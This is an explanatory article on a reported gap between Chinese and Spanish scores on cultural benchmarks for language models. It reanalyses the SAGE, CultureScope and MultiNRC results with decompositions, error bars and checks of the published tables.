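# Why a language model can score higher on Chinese than on Spanish cultural tasks

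## What is being compared when a model scores differently in two languages?

Some large language models answer questions about Chinese culture asked in Chinese more accurately than questions about Spanish-speaking cultures asked in Spanish. The best-known figures come from *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), in which the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.40 in Chinese and 0.25 in Spanish on the paper's SAGE test.

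### Models, tokens and scores

A large language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text so that it can write, translate, summarise or answer questions. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters when the model makes mistakes. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. The training data is the text used in these stages.

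Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama 3, from the American company Meta, has a dictionary of 128,000 tokens. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) gives the example of "picture", which is a single token, and "picnic", which is split into "pic" and "nic". Training data is also usually measured in tokens.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. How good a given accuracy is depends partly on the format, since guessing gets about half of true/false questions right. A cultural task is a question whose answer depends on the customs, history, beliefs or shared references of a particular society. Some cultural tasks don't fit a format with one right answer. About 17 percent of SAGE's items require a short written answer, which is scored from 0 to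 100 using rubrics written by experts. A SAGE score therefore appears to combine right-or-wrong marks with judgments of quality.

Many other benchmarks use a second language model to mark open answers, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge. It is cheap and fast, and in early tests in English the strongest judges agreed with people more than 80 percent of the time. The same tests also found that judges were influenced by the order in which they saw two answers, and that they favoured longer answers and their own output. There is less evidence for other languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that of 650 papers mentioning the method, only 33 focus on multilingual settings or on languages with little data. Many of those used a single judge and relied on it too heavily.

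A judge model can react to the language of a comparison even when the content stays the same. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) showed four judge models 419 pairs of answers in English, in Chinese and in a mixture of the two. Moving away from English reversed between 10.7 and 14.4 percent of the judges' preferences, and every judge was most accurate in English. These figures can't be used to adjust a Chinese or Spanish score, because they measure reversed preferences rather than lost marks and Yin did not test Spanish. They are still a reason for caution, because a judge that marks Spanish answers more harshly than Chinese ones would create a score gap between equally good answers.

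### Two things change at once

Moving from a Chinese cultural test to a Spanish one changes the query language, the language in which a question reaches the model. It also changes the culture that the question is about. These usually travel together, but they don't have to. Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, give the example of a Spanish speaker who asks, in Spanish, how people in China use tea. Their design treats language and culture as separate dimensions. For Chinese and Spanish it gives four cells:

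| | Question in Chinese | Question in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| About Chinese culture | A | B |
| About a Spanish-speaking culture | C | D |

The Chinese–Spanish gap is A minus D, in percentage points, so a positive gap means the Chinese score is higher. The gap is hard to interpret mainly because A and D are in different rows and different columns.

If A is 0.40 and D is 0.25, invented values for B and C show how the same gap can have different causes. If B is 0.25 and C is 0.40, the model does worse in Spanish whatever the subject, so language explains the whole gap. If B is 0.40 and C is 0.25, the model does as well in Spanish as in Chinese, but worse on Spanish-speaking cultures in either language. The remedies would be quite different, but a study that reports only A and D would give the same two numbers in both cases. SAGE has one set of questions for each language, so its published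 scores fill A and D at most.

One more cell allows a first decomposition. With B in hand,

A − D = (A − B) + (B − D).

The first bracket keeps the culture and changes the language. The second keeps the language and changes the culture. A study could equally go through C:

A − D = (A − C) + (C − D).

Here the first bracket is the change of culture and the second is the change of language. The two routes can give different results. Suppose that B and C are both 0.20 because the model does better whenever language and culture match. The route through B then attributes 20 points to language and −5 to culture, while the route through C attributes 20 to culture and −5 to language. Both answers are valid but incomplete, and detecting the disagreement requires scores for all four cells. Averaging the two routes gives 7.5 points each to language and culture, which add up to the gap of 15.

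Models sometimes score higher when the language of a question matches the country it is about. Ying and colleagues put everyday questions to eight models, with 500 questions for each combination of language and country. On questions about China, the models scored on average 8.8 points higher in Chinese than in English, but on questions about Iran, they scored about one point lower in Persian than in English. Scores can also differ widely between countries when the language stays the same. In Spanish, the small model Llama-3-8B scored 74.5 on questions about the United States and 58.9 on questions about Spain.

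To save time and money, though, Ying and colleagues built only combinations that use English or ask about the United States. Their study includes no questions in Chinese about Spain or in Spanish about China, so B and C are empty.

English can serve as a bridge instead. Let A′ and D′ be the scores on the same Chinese and Spanish questions after translation into English. Then

A − D = (A − A′) + (A′ − D′) + (D′ − D).

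The middle term compares the two cultures in one language, and the outer terms show how moving to English changes the score for each culture. *CultureScope* (2025) allows this comparison because it covers Chinese and Spanish culture in both English and the local language. Nearly all of its models did well on questions about religion in Spanish culture when asked in Spanish, and poorly on the same questions in English. For questions about family and household, the pattern reversed. A single average for "the effect of asking in Spanish" would hide this difference between topics.

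The rows of the table are harder to compare than the columns. A and B can use the same questions in two languages, so only the language changes, apart from any flaws in the translation. A and C must use different questions, and one set may be harder. Ying and colleagues limit this problem by filling in shared templates, such as a question about the most popular sports team in a given country. But that question is still easier for a country where one team dominates than for a country with several rivals.

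Questions originally written in a language by native speakers can test local knowledge that translated questions miss, but nothing guarantees that the Spanish questions are as hard as the Chinese ones. *MSQA* (2026) strongly favors authenticity, with 1,064 questions from local sources in 11 language groups, each with a single verifiable answer. Its stated aim is to separate a model's ability in a language from its knowledge of the culture.

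*The Masked Advantage* (2026) controls for language proficiency. For each of 13 languages, it has local cultural questions, the same questions in English, and a set in the local language whose answers do not depend on any culture. The last set measures how well a model handles the language regardless of subject. A model that is weak in the language would probably lose points on cultural questions too, however much it had learned about the culture. The 13 languages include Chinese but not Spanish, so in this comparison the control is available only for Chinese.

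### Is Spanish a lower-resource language?

A natural first guess is that models have less Spanish than Chinese to learn from. The amount of usable text and data that exists for a language is called its resource level. This is a matter of degree, but researchers often sort languages into bands, and many use the scheme from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). The scheme has six classes, based on two measures. The first is the number of labelled datasets, in which people have annotated the material for some task, listed in two large catalogues. The second is the number of Wikipedia pages, used to measure unlabelled text. Class 0, "The Left-Behinds", holds 2,191 languages with next to no data, 88 percent of the total. Class 5, "The Winners", holds seven. Class 4 has about as much unlabelled text as class 5 but fewer labelled datasets.

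Spanish is in class 5, alongside English, German, Japanese and French. The paper is less explicit about Mandarin, which it mentions among several languages in classes 4 and 5. However, *MMLU-ProX* (2025) ranks 28 languages other than English by the same scheme, with Chinese first and Spanish fifth. Japanese and French rank below Chinese and are both in class 5, so Chinese must be in class 5 too.

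Other measures give similar results. *MLAIRE* (2026), which merges classes 4 and 5 into one band, rates both Spanish and Simplified Chinese "High". *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) lists both among the languages that each make up more than 1 percent of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) uses a similar measure and places Spanish in its top tier of seven languages with more than 100 billion tokens each.

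So Spanish is "lower-resource" only in relative terms. Like every other language, it has less data than English. A particular developer may also have less data in Spanish than in Chinese, but the reverse happens too. *Blessing of Multilinguality* (2025) collects figures showing equal shares for the two languages in Meta's Llama 2 and about five times as much Spanish as Chinese in Google's PaLM. Newer developers rarely publish such numbers, and Chen and Jumelet note that none of the models they tested came with its training data.

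Resource levels are also limited as an explanation because they measure how much text exists in a language, while cultural tasks depend on text about a society. A Spanish web page about Korean television adds to the resources of Spanish but gives a model no information about Peru.

### Fifteen points or sixty percent

The gap between DeepSeek-R1's scores, 0.40 for Chinese and 0.25 for Spanish, can be correctly described in several ways. The difference is 15 percentage points. The Chinese score is 60 percent higher than the Spanish score, and the Spanish score is 37.5 percent lower than the Chinese score. The gap looks smaller when measured by wrong answers, because 75 per 100 in Spanish is only 25 percent more than 60 per 100 in Chinese.

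The choice between percentage points and ratios matters because headlines tend to give a percentage without saying which it is. Guo and colleagues write that Chinese tasks outperform Spanish ones "by 15-60%" across comparable models, but don't specify which they mean. For DeepSeek-R1, the model they single out, the gap is 15 percentage points, or 60% in relative terms.

Ratios are especially misleading when scores are low. The weakest model in the SAGE results, a small one from the LLaMA family, scored 0.04 in Chinese and 0.03 in Spanish, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.41 and 0.40. Both gaps are 0.01, but as a ratio the Chinese advantage is 33 percent for the LLaMA model and 2.5 percent for GPT-4o. The LLaMA model's actual gap may be close to zero, because scores just above and just below 0.035 round to 0.04 and 0.03.

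Points are the safer unit for the Chinese–Spanish gap, but scores cannot go below 0 or above 1, so a model that fails or passes nearly everything has little room to show a gap. A small gap at either end of the scale is therefore weak evidence that a model treats the two languages alike.

### Why parameter count drops out

Guo and colleagues also remark that the gap appears "despite equivalent parameter scales". That would be informative if they were comparing two different models, but a single model has the same number of parameters whichever language a user writes in. *AI Model Registries* (2024) explains this number as a measure of a model's size. Because the model's size is the same in both tests, it cannot cause the difference in scores.

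Training on much more Chinese text than Spanish, or on Spanish text with little about the cultures being tested, would make the model's parameter values better suited to the Chinese tasks. The same values are used in every test, and the imbalance shows up in the scores when the questions change.

The argument assumes that both tests are run on the same model. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a model's weights usually stay fixed after deployment, but some models keep learning, and developers also replace old versions with new ones. A study that ran its Chinese questions in March and its Spanish ones in June could therefore have tested two models under one name. Bengio and colleagues also describe ChatGPT as a system that combines several models of different sizes, and a product of that kind could in principle send the two languages to different models.

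Mixture-of-experts models are another complication, because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Chen and Jumelet tested one, a version of Qwen 3 from the Chinese company Alibaba, which has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion for each token. Chinese and Spanish questions may well activate different parameters, but the model uses 3 billion in both cases, so the argument still holds. It would need rechecking only for a model whose number of active parameters varied with the input.

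Size can still matter in comparisons between models. A larger model may score higher in both languages, and the gap between its two scores may be wider or narrower than a smaller model's. A study of this would have to compare models of different sizes trained on the same data, because otherwise an effect of the data could be mistaken for an effect of size.

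## Where does the claim that Chinese beats Spanish come from, and does its data support it?

The claim is based on seven models that Guo and colleagues tested in Chinese and Spanish for their December 2025 SAGE paper. Their own table does not support a general Chinese lead of "15-60%". Three models score higher in Chinese and four in Spanish, and the average across all seven is the same in both languages.

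### How SAGE works

SAGE has 4,530 items about 210 core concepts, which are ideas and symbols with a particular meaning in a culture. In an example from Guo and colleagues, justice may suggest social harmony and ritual propriety in a Confucian setting, and divine fairness in an Islamic one. The concepts fall into nine categories: metaphor and symbolism, daily life, modernity, aesthetics, ways of thinking, ethics, social order, religion, and cosmology. The last five cover values and beliefs rather than visible customs.

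Four experts compiled the concepts that many cultures share. For concepts specific to one culture, a language model suggested candidates, and the experts accepted, revised or rejected them. Every concept needed support from at least one academic source. The experts had backgrounds in conceptual history, intercultural sociology, applied linguistics and cognitive psychology. All four work in English, and three also work in Chinese and two in Spanish.

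Each item places a concept in one of 15 scenarios, such as a wedding, a discussion after a film or an exchange of festival stories. The prompt doesn't name the concept, so the model has to infer it from the situation. Most items offer fixed options, and at least one wrong option must be a plausible misreading.

An item built from the published templates might describe a guest at a mourning ritual abroad who learns that the butterfly has a special meaning there. The model has to choose the guest's reply. The guest could ask the hosts to explain the symbol, assume that butterflies mean the same thing everywhere, equate the butterfly with a symbol from home, or call the belief outdated. The first reply is the safe one, and the other three are types of traps that Guo and colleagues describe.

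Annotators who knew the culture wrote the questions, which then went through three rounds of review. Two reviewers rated each item from 1 to 5 for cultural fidelity, depth of reasoning and quality of language. Items that averaged below 4 on any of these were revised or excluded, and a third person stepped in when the two reviewers differed by more than a point. Questions that only tested recall, such as what a red envelope means, did not qualify. Guo and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.87 for the reviewers, where 1 is perfect agreement.

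The procedure is careful, but agreement about quality doesn't make the two sets of questions equally hard. Many of the right answers also depend on judgment. The design notes recommend explaining answers by their attitude and how well they fit the situation, rather than simply dividing them into right and wrong. If the people who wrote the Spanish items were stricter about what counted as a right answer than those who wrote the Chinese ones, the same model would score lower in Spanish.

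### The scores behind the claim

Guo and colleagues ran the test three times. The first time, they gave the models only the scenario. The other two times, they added an explanation of the relevant cultural concept to the prompt, a method called concept injection. "Weak" injection adds a one-sentence definition, and "strong" injection adds a detailed account of how cultures differ over the concept. Each cell below gives the Chinese score, the Spanish score and the gap in percentage points.

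| Model | No explanation | Weak injection | Strong injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2.5-7B | 0.04 / 0.03 (+1) | 0.23 / 0.20 (+3) | 0.31 / 0.28 (+3) |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.10 / 0.13 (−3) | 0.38 / 0.32 (+6) | 0.35 / 0.31 (+4) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.11 / 0.15 (−4) | 0.48 / 0.40 (+8) | 0.75 / 0.61 (+14) |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.23 / 0.32 (−9) | 0.55 / 0.48 (+7) | 0.89 / 0.76 (+13) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.40 / 0.25 (+15) | 0.49 / 0.35 (+14) | 0.85 / 0.62 (+23) |
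| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.38 / 0.39 (−1) | 0.82 / 0.72 (+10) | 0.89 / 0.78 (+11) |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 / 0.40 (+1) | 0.85 / 0.75 (+10) | 0.91 / 0.81 (+10) |

Without an explanation, the seven models average 0.24 in each language. If DeepSeek-R1 is left out, Spanish leads by 0.24 to 0.21. Even if "15-60%" is a ratio, only DeepSeek-R1 and the smallest LLaMA model have a Chinese lead in that range. Qwen3-14B scores 39 percent higher in Spanish than in Chinese. Both Qwen models come from Alibaba, so having a Chinese developer doesn't guarantee that a model will score higher in Chinese.

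DeepSeek-R1 is the outlier, with Chinese ahead of Spanish in all nine categories by 13 to 18 points. GPT-4o's results are mixed, with Chinese leading by 7 points on metaphor and Spanish leading by 4 on both aesthetics and religion. Training data may explain the difference. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developer's report on the model, describes its base model as trained on multiple languages, "especially English and Chinese".

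### When the prompt explains the concept

Once the prompt contains an explanation, all seven models score higher on Chinese than on Spanish. The average gap grows from zero to 8 points with weak injection and to 11 with strong injection. GPT-4o's gap grows from 1 point to 10, and DeepSeek-R1's from 15 to 23. Qwen3-14B goes from scoring 9 points higher on Spanish to scoring 13 points higher on Chinese.

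Strong injection raised the Chinese score by more points than the Spanish score for every model. Guo and colleagues describe the opposite, writing that gaps between the languages "diminish significantly under stronger prompts" and that injection helps more in Spanish. Their description fits only two models, and only when the gap is measured as a ratio. DeepSeek-R1's Chinese lead falls from 60 percent to 37 percent, and the smallest LLaMA model's falls from 33 percent to 11 percent.

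The mistake may come from how the paper presents its results. Beside each score with injection, the table has a second number labeled as a multiplicative improvement. This number is the old score divided by the new one, so a larger number means a smaller improvement. For example, GPT-4o's rise in Chinese from 0.41 to 0.91 appears as 0.45. With strong injection, the Spanish number is larger than the Chinese one for five of the seven models, so a reader who relied on the label would conclude that Spanish had gained more.

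If models did worse in Spanish only because they didn't know the concepts, explaining the concepts should have closed the gap, but it didn't. Chinese scores didn't have more room to improve, and strong injection recovered a larger share of the missing marks in Chinese than in Spanish. The shares were 75 and 49 percent for DeepSeek-R1, and 85 and 68 percent for GPT-4o.

So something other than missing concepts must hold the Spanish scores down. The models may be worse at reading a Spanish explanation or at applying it to a scenario. The explanations may be less helpful in Spanish, or the Spanish items may be harder or have more debatable answers. SAGE's results don't show which of these is responsible. All of them could also have been present in the test without explanations, but hidden because that test was so hard in both languages. If so, the scores with explanations are better evidence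 of a Spanish disadvantage than the scores behind the "15-60%" claim, but the disadvantage isn't simply ignorance of Spanish-speaking cultures.

The high scores with strong injection don't establish Guo and colleagues' other conclusion, that models often have the cultural knowledge but fail to retrieve and apply it. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) gave three models scenarios from 75 countries and sometimes stated a norm that contradicted the real one. The false statement lowered the share of culturally correct answers by 32 to 47 percentage points, even where a model had answered correctly when told only the country. Whether the models accepted a norm depended on how the prompt presented it, not on whether it was true. A model that follows whatever is in the prompt can score well after a detailed explanation without knowing the culture beforehand, so strong injection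 may come close to a test of reading comprehension.

### Which gaps are larger than chance?

A benchmark contains only some of the questions that its writers could have asked, and a different selection would give somewhat different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to estimate this uncertainty. For answers marked right or wrong, the standard error of a score p on n independent questions is

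SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

For two scores from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is

SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

About 95 percent of the time, the true difference lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one.

If SAGE's 4,530 items are split evenly, each language has 2,265. DeepSeek-R1's standard errors are then 0.0103 in Chinese and 0.0091 in Spanish, and the standard error of the difference is 0.0137. Its gap is 15 points, give or take 2.7, so the choice of questions alone is very unlikely to explain it. GPT-4o's gap is 1 point, give or take 2.9, which is compatible with a small lead for either language. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, similarly warns that a 2-point difference between two models on a few thousand items is often within the noise.

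The same calculation for the other models counts against the general claim that Chinese beats Spanish. The gaps for GPT-3.5-Turbo and the smallest LLaMA model could be noise. Four gaps are too large to be noise, and three of them favor Spanish (LLaMA3-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-14B).

Written answers in SAGE can earn partial credit. Partial marks vary less than marks of 0 and 1, so the formula usually overestimates the standard error. Related questions make it underestimate the error. SAGE has about ten items per concept in each language, and a model that misunderstands a concept may well get several of them wrong. Miller found that accounting for such clusters made the standard error about three times as large on one popular benchmark and only 10 percent larger on another.

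In the worst case, a model would get all the items about a concept right or all of them wrong, leaving only 210 independent observations per language. DeepSeek-R1's gap would then be 15 ± 8.8 points, which still excludes zero. Qwen3-14B's 9-point Spanish lead would barely exclude zero, with a margin of error of 8.5 points, and the smaller Spanish leads would not exclude it. With strong injection, the Chinese lead would still exclude zero for every model except the two LLaMAs.

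Guo and colleagues' tables have no error bars, which is normal in the field. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The calculation above also doesn't cover every source of variation. A model's word choices are usually partly random, so the same model can score differently on a second run.

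### Scores below guessing

Several SAGE scores are lower than a model should get by guessing. Guessing earns next to nothing on the 17 percent of items that need a written answer. If all the others had four options, the guessing floor would be 0.83 × 0.25 = 0.21. True/false questions raise it. If they make up a fifth of all items, the floor is

(0.63 × 0.25) + (0.20 × 0.50) = 0.26.

Eight of the 14 scores without an explanation fall below 0.26, including DeepSeek-R1's 0.25 in Spanish and Qwen3-14B's 0.23 in Chinese. Six of those are below 0.21. The smallest LLaMA model scored 0.04 and 0.03, far worse than random guessing.

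The floor for random guessing would be lower if some questions had more than one correct option. There are 15 ways to select at least one of four options, so a random selection is exactly right only one time in 15. Models also often misunderstand such questions and choose only one option. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which models did this on 10 to 33 percent of the questions that required several options, and got no credit even when the option they chose was one of the correct ones.

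The traps are another possible reason. A model that consistently chooses a plausible misreading will do worse than one that guesses at random, and in that case the low score reflects a real weakness.

The scoring may also have counted missing or unreadable answers as wrong, which can make a model look worse in one language than another when it isn't. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), researchers told models to put their final answer in a box and used a program to extract it. For Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, extraction failed on 98 percent of the Korean responses and 13 percent of the English ones. After the researchers improved the program, the Korean failure rate dropped to 1 percent. The correction barely changed the ranking of the 15 models, because most of them had followed the instruction, but it could have changed the conclusion about Gemma.

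The scoring program might have missed some of DeepSeek-R1's Spanish answers if the model wrote them partly in Chinese or English. Its experimental predecessor, R1-Zero, tended to mix languages, though the developers trained R1 to be more consistent. To produce the whole gap, the program would have had to miss 37.5 percent of the Spanish answers and none of the Chinese ones, which would lower a Spanish score of 40 percent to 25 percent (0.40 × 0.625 = 0.25). That would be unusual for a strong model. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) classified 5,823 failures by 18 models on basic tasks and found that 95 percent were wrong answers, 3 percent were refusals and 2 percent were responses that ran out of space.

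The injection results are also evidence against a constant formatting problem. Qwen2.5-14B's score in Chinese rose from 0.11 to 0.75 when the prompt explained the concept, and explaining a cultural concept shouldn't fix how a model formats its answers. For the Qwen models, at least, the traps are the more likely reason for the low scores.

The table's scores for LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B are harder to explain. The models come from different companies and differ in size, but in the tests without an explanation, their scores are within 2 points of each other in all nine categories and both languages. Qwen2.5-14B is 1 or 2 points higher in 17 of the 18 comparisons. Unless the two models failed on much the same questions, chance alone should have produced larger differences. A flaw in the scoring or an error in compiling the table could have this effect. Comparing the two models' individual answers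 would show why their scores are so close. More generally, Bean and colleagues advise developers to test separately whether models can handle the answer format.

### How much of the claim is left

The text and the tables disagree in other places too. Guo and colleagues write that strong injection raised DeepSeek-R1's Chinese score by 0.57, but the table shows 0.45. They give GPT-4o's Spanish average with strong injection as 0.86, but the table shows 0.81. They also list the smallest model as LLaMA2.5-7B, although Meta never released a Llama 2.5.

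An extension to Korean has similar problems. Guo and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-14B and DeepSeek-R1 in six of the nine categories and report that the gap between Chinese and Korean is markedly smaller than the gap between Chinese and Spanish, which they attribute to the Confucian heritage that China and Korea share. This holds for DeepSeek-R1, whose average gap is about 12 points in Korean and 23 in Spanish with strong injection. For Qwen2.5-14B the gaps are 11 and 13, which isn't a marked difference. The Chinese scores also differ between the two tests. On ethics, Qwen2.5-14B scores 0.88 in the Korean comparison and 0.70 in the main results with strong injection. The tests may have used different prompts or items, in which case the gaps aren't comparable.

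Even with accurate tables, SAGE could not show why a gap exists, because Guo and colleagues did not translate either set of questions into another language, even English. The models it tested are also old. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o were already dated when the paper came out, and DeepSeek-R1 is from January 2025.

The best-supported result is that DeepSeek-R1 scored lower in Spanish than in Chinese. The gap appears in all nine categories and at every level of explanation, and it is too large to be explained by sampling error, even under pessimistic assumptions. But it comes from only one model and one set of questions. The data support the general claim only in a narrower form than Guo and colleagues gave it. After a detailed explanation of the concept, five of the seven models scored clearly higher on the Chinese items than on the Spanish ones. The difference could be due to the models or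 to the items, and determining which would require other tests that cover both languages, such as *CultureScope*.

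## Do other cultural tests in both languages find the same gap?

Two other tests, both released in 2025 before SAGE, cover Chinese and Spanish. A language model wrote the questions in *CultureScope* from web pages, while native speakers wrote those in *MultiNRC* (Fabbri, Mares and colleagues, 2025). In both tests, most models score higher on Chinese than on Spanish when the questions are in the local language. When the questions are in English, the two tests give opposite results.

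### Questions generated from web pages

Guo and Jiang, who are listed first and second on the SAGE paper, also worked on *CultureScope*, so it is not a fully independent check on SAGE. But it uses a different method, which starts from a list of 140 topics in three layers. The top layer covers public facts and rules, such as holidays, traffic signs and date formats. The middle layer covers habits, such as greetings, gifts and business meetings, and the bottom layer covers family, gender, values and religion.

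For each topic, the researchers searched Google for a phrase such as "Celebration of Festivals in Spanish culture". GPT-4o filtered the pages and condensed them into short statements, for example that the legal drinking age in Spain is 18. The researchers also used some hand-picked specialist websites. A language model then wrote each question and its reference answer from a few randomly chosen statements. This produced 11,962 statements and about 44,000 questions.

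There are four kinds of questions. Factual questions cover what happens, and conceptual questions cover what it means. Misleading questions contain a stereotype that the model should detect, and multi-hop questions require it to combine several facts. In one conceptual question, colleagues in Spain suggest coffee after a formal meeting, and the correct answer is that the purpose is to build personal trust. Some questions are multiple-choice. Others need a written answer, and the grading is fairly lenient because a judge model marks an answer wrong only if it contradicts the reference.

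Two people per culture checked a sample and accepted at least 97 percent of the statements and 99 percent of the questions. For the questions, they checked only whether the question, the answer and the underlying statement fit together. They did not compare the difficulty of the Chinese and Spanish sets.

Each cell below gives the score on Chinese culture, the score on Spanish culture and the difference in percentage points. PolyLM is a family of models with extra multilingual training.

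| Model | Asked in Chinese / Spanish | Both asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.827 / 0.659 (+16.8) | 0.741 / 0.832 (−9.1) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.871 / 0.745 (+12.6) | 0.783 / 0.870 (−8.7) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.586 / 0.753 (−16.7) | 0.798 / 0.861 (−6.3) |
| Llama3-8B | 0.655 / 0.563 (+9.2) | 0.651 / 0.800 (−14.9) |
| GPT-4o | 0.773 / 0.761 (+1.2) | 0.780 / 0.875 (−9.5) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.870 / 0.664 (+20.6) | 0.837 / 0.845 (−0.8) |
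| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.675 / 0.644 (+3.1) | 0.794 / 0.879 (−8.5) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.893 / 0.734 (+15.9) | 0.796 / 0.834 (−3.8) |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 0.838 / 0.713 (+12.5) | 0.779 / 0.827 (−4.8) |
| PolyLM-7B | 0.141 / 0.057 (+8.4) | 0.111 / 0.113 (−0.2) |
| PolyLM-13B | 0.330 / 0.204 (+12.6) | 0.225 / 0.458 (−23.3) |

In the local languages, Chinese leads in 10 of the 11 rows, and the average gap is 8.7 points. Each set has about 11,000 questions, but the published scores seem to come from only 560 of them, or four per topic. Nearly every score for geography and customs is a multiple of one sixtieth, which fits four questions on each of that category's 15 topics. With 560 questions per set, DeepSeek-R1's gap is 20.6 points, give or take 4.8, and GPT-4o's is 1.2, give or take 5.0. The leads for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 could therefore be noise, but the other eight are too large to be.

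DeepSeek-R1 scores higher in Chinese than in Spanish in all five categories that *CultureScope* reports. Its widest gap, 25 points, is on regulation and policy, which includes parking rules, units of measurement and financial regulation. Its gap on values and beliefs is 20 points. GPT-4o scores higher in Spanish in four of the five categories. Its small overall lead in Chinese comes from the fifth, personal choices and habits, which makes up about half of the questions.

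The exception, Qwen2.5-32B, looks like an error. It scored 0.586 on Chinese culture in Chinese, while its smaller siblings scored 0.827 and 0.871. On Chinese culture in English, it outscored both. Its Chinese scores are low in every category, from 0.55 to 0.67, so missing knowledge of one subject can't explain them. Unreadable or cut-off answers could, since the experiment limited each answer to 1,024 new tokens. DeepSeek-V3 also lost 12 points when the questions about China were in Chinese rather than English, which is surprising for a model from a Chinese developer. If something went wrong with the Chinese runs of these two models, the table understates the Chinese lead. Without Qwen2.5-32B, the average gap is 11.3 points.

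### The order reverses in English

In English, scores are higher for Spanish culture in all 11 rows, by an average of 8.2 points. DeepSeek-R1's difference is too small to be meaningful, but most of the others are large enough.

It is tempting to use English as a bridge and split the gap in the local languages into three parts. On average, the models score 1.5 points higher on Chinese culture in Chinese than in English, and 15.4 points lower on Spanish culture in Spanish than in English. With the 8.2-point Spanish lead in English, this gives

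1.5 − 8.2 + 15.4 = 8.7.

Read this way, the whole gap, and more, would come from the models' difficulties with Spanish.

But the comparison through English only works if the English questions are translations of the Spanish and Chinese ones, and they aren't. The researchers searched for pages and generated questions separately in each language. This produced 2,767 statements in English and 2,483 in Spanish for Spanish culture, and 3,177 in English and 3,535 in Chinese for Chinese culture. When the paper compares topics, it refers to "the same questions in English", but these can only be questions on the same topics. The earlier contrast between religion and family questions has the same weakness.

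So the 15.4 points combine the effect of the language with any difference in difficulty between the two sets. English pages about Spain are often written for foreigners and may lead to easier questions. For instance, one question is whether the Las Fallas festival in Valencia is known for fireworks and bonfires, ice sculptures, water fountains or sandcastles. A model could learn the answer from a single travel guide.

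Culture and tourism sites supplied about 20 percent of the statements in the Spanish-language collection, but only a small share of those in the Chinese one. Models also did clearly worse on misleading questions about Spanish culture than on other kinds. This difference was smaller and less consistent for Chinese culture. Stereotypes about Spain may be more likely to lead models to wrong answers, or the generator may have produced trickier questions about Spain.

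Ying and colleagues used the term "Cultural-Linguistic Synergy" for the advantage of asking about a culture in its own language. Given that advantage, models should score higher on Spanish culture in Spanish than in English, but in *CultureScope* every model does worse in Spanish. The separate English questions are one possible reason for the disagreement.

### Questions written by native speakers

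MultiNRC comes from Scale AI, an American company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. Its 1,055 questions are in French, Spanish and Chinese and fall into four categories: culture and tradition, mathematics that depends on local knowledge, grammar, and wordplay. The cultural category has 122 questions in Spanish and 90 in Chinese.

Native speakers wrote each question and a short, checkable answer. Purely factual questions were not allowed. In one Spanish question, someone wants to be in Cancún for Candlemas in 2026 and have two full weekends at the beach. The model has to know that Candlemas is on 2 February, work out that this is a Monday in 2026, and suggest flying out on Friday, 30 January and back on Monday, 9 February. A Chinese question is about the first Qing emperor who was born and grew up in Beijing. The model has to work out that his last empress held the title for one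 day before she died.

Fabbri and colleagues tested 14 models and model settings and used GPT-4.1 to mark the answers. It agreed with human markers more than 95 percent of the time. Annotators also translated the cultural and mathematical questions into English, so these questions, unlike those in *CultureScope*, are the same in both languages.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the cultural category, with Chinese first. The English scores are the original scores plus the changes that Fabbri and colleagues report, so they may be off by a tenth of a point due to rounding. An asterisk marks the five models used in selecting the questions.

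| Model | Original language | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 50.0 / 45.9 (+4.1) | 57.8 / 50.0 (+7.8) |
| o3, high effort | 48.9 / 46.7 (+2.2) | 55.6 / 40.1 (+15.5) |
| o3, medium effort | 52.2 / 46.7 (+5.5) | 43.3 / 45.1 (−1.8) |
| o4-mini* | 16.7 / 20.5 (−3.8) | 25.6 / 27.9 (−2.3) |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.3 / 27.0 (−13.7) | 21.1 / 28.6 (−7.5) |
| GPT-4o | 15.6 / 13.9 (+1.7) | 22.3 / 18.8 (+3.5) |
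| Gemini 2.5 Pro* | 61.1 / 40.2 (+20.9) | 61.1 / 41.8 (+19.3) |
| Claude Opus 4, thinking | 54.4 / 20.5 (+33.9) | 46.6 / 26.2 (+20.4) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 45.6 / 23.8 (+21.8) | 42.3 / 24.6 (+17.7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.8 / 11.5 (+16.3) | 26.7 / 15.6 (+11.1) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking* | 21.1 / 23.8 (−2.7) | 26.7 / 23.8 (+2.9) |
| DeepSeek-R1, original* | 53.3 / 13.9 (+39.4) | 45.5 / 18.0 (+27.5) |
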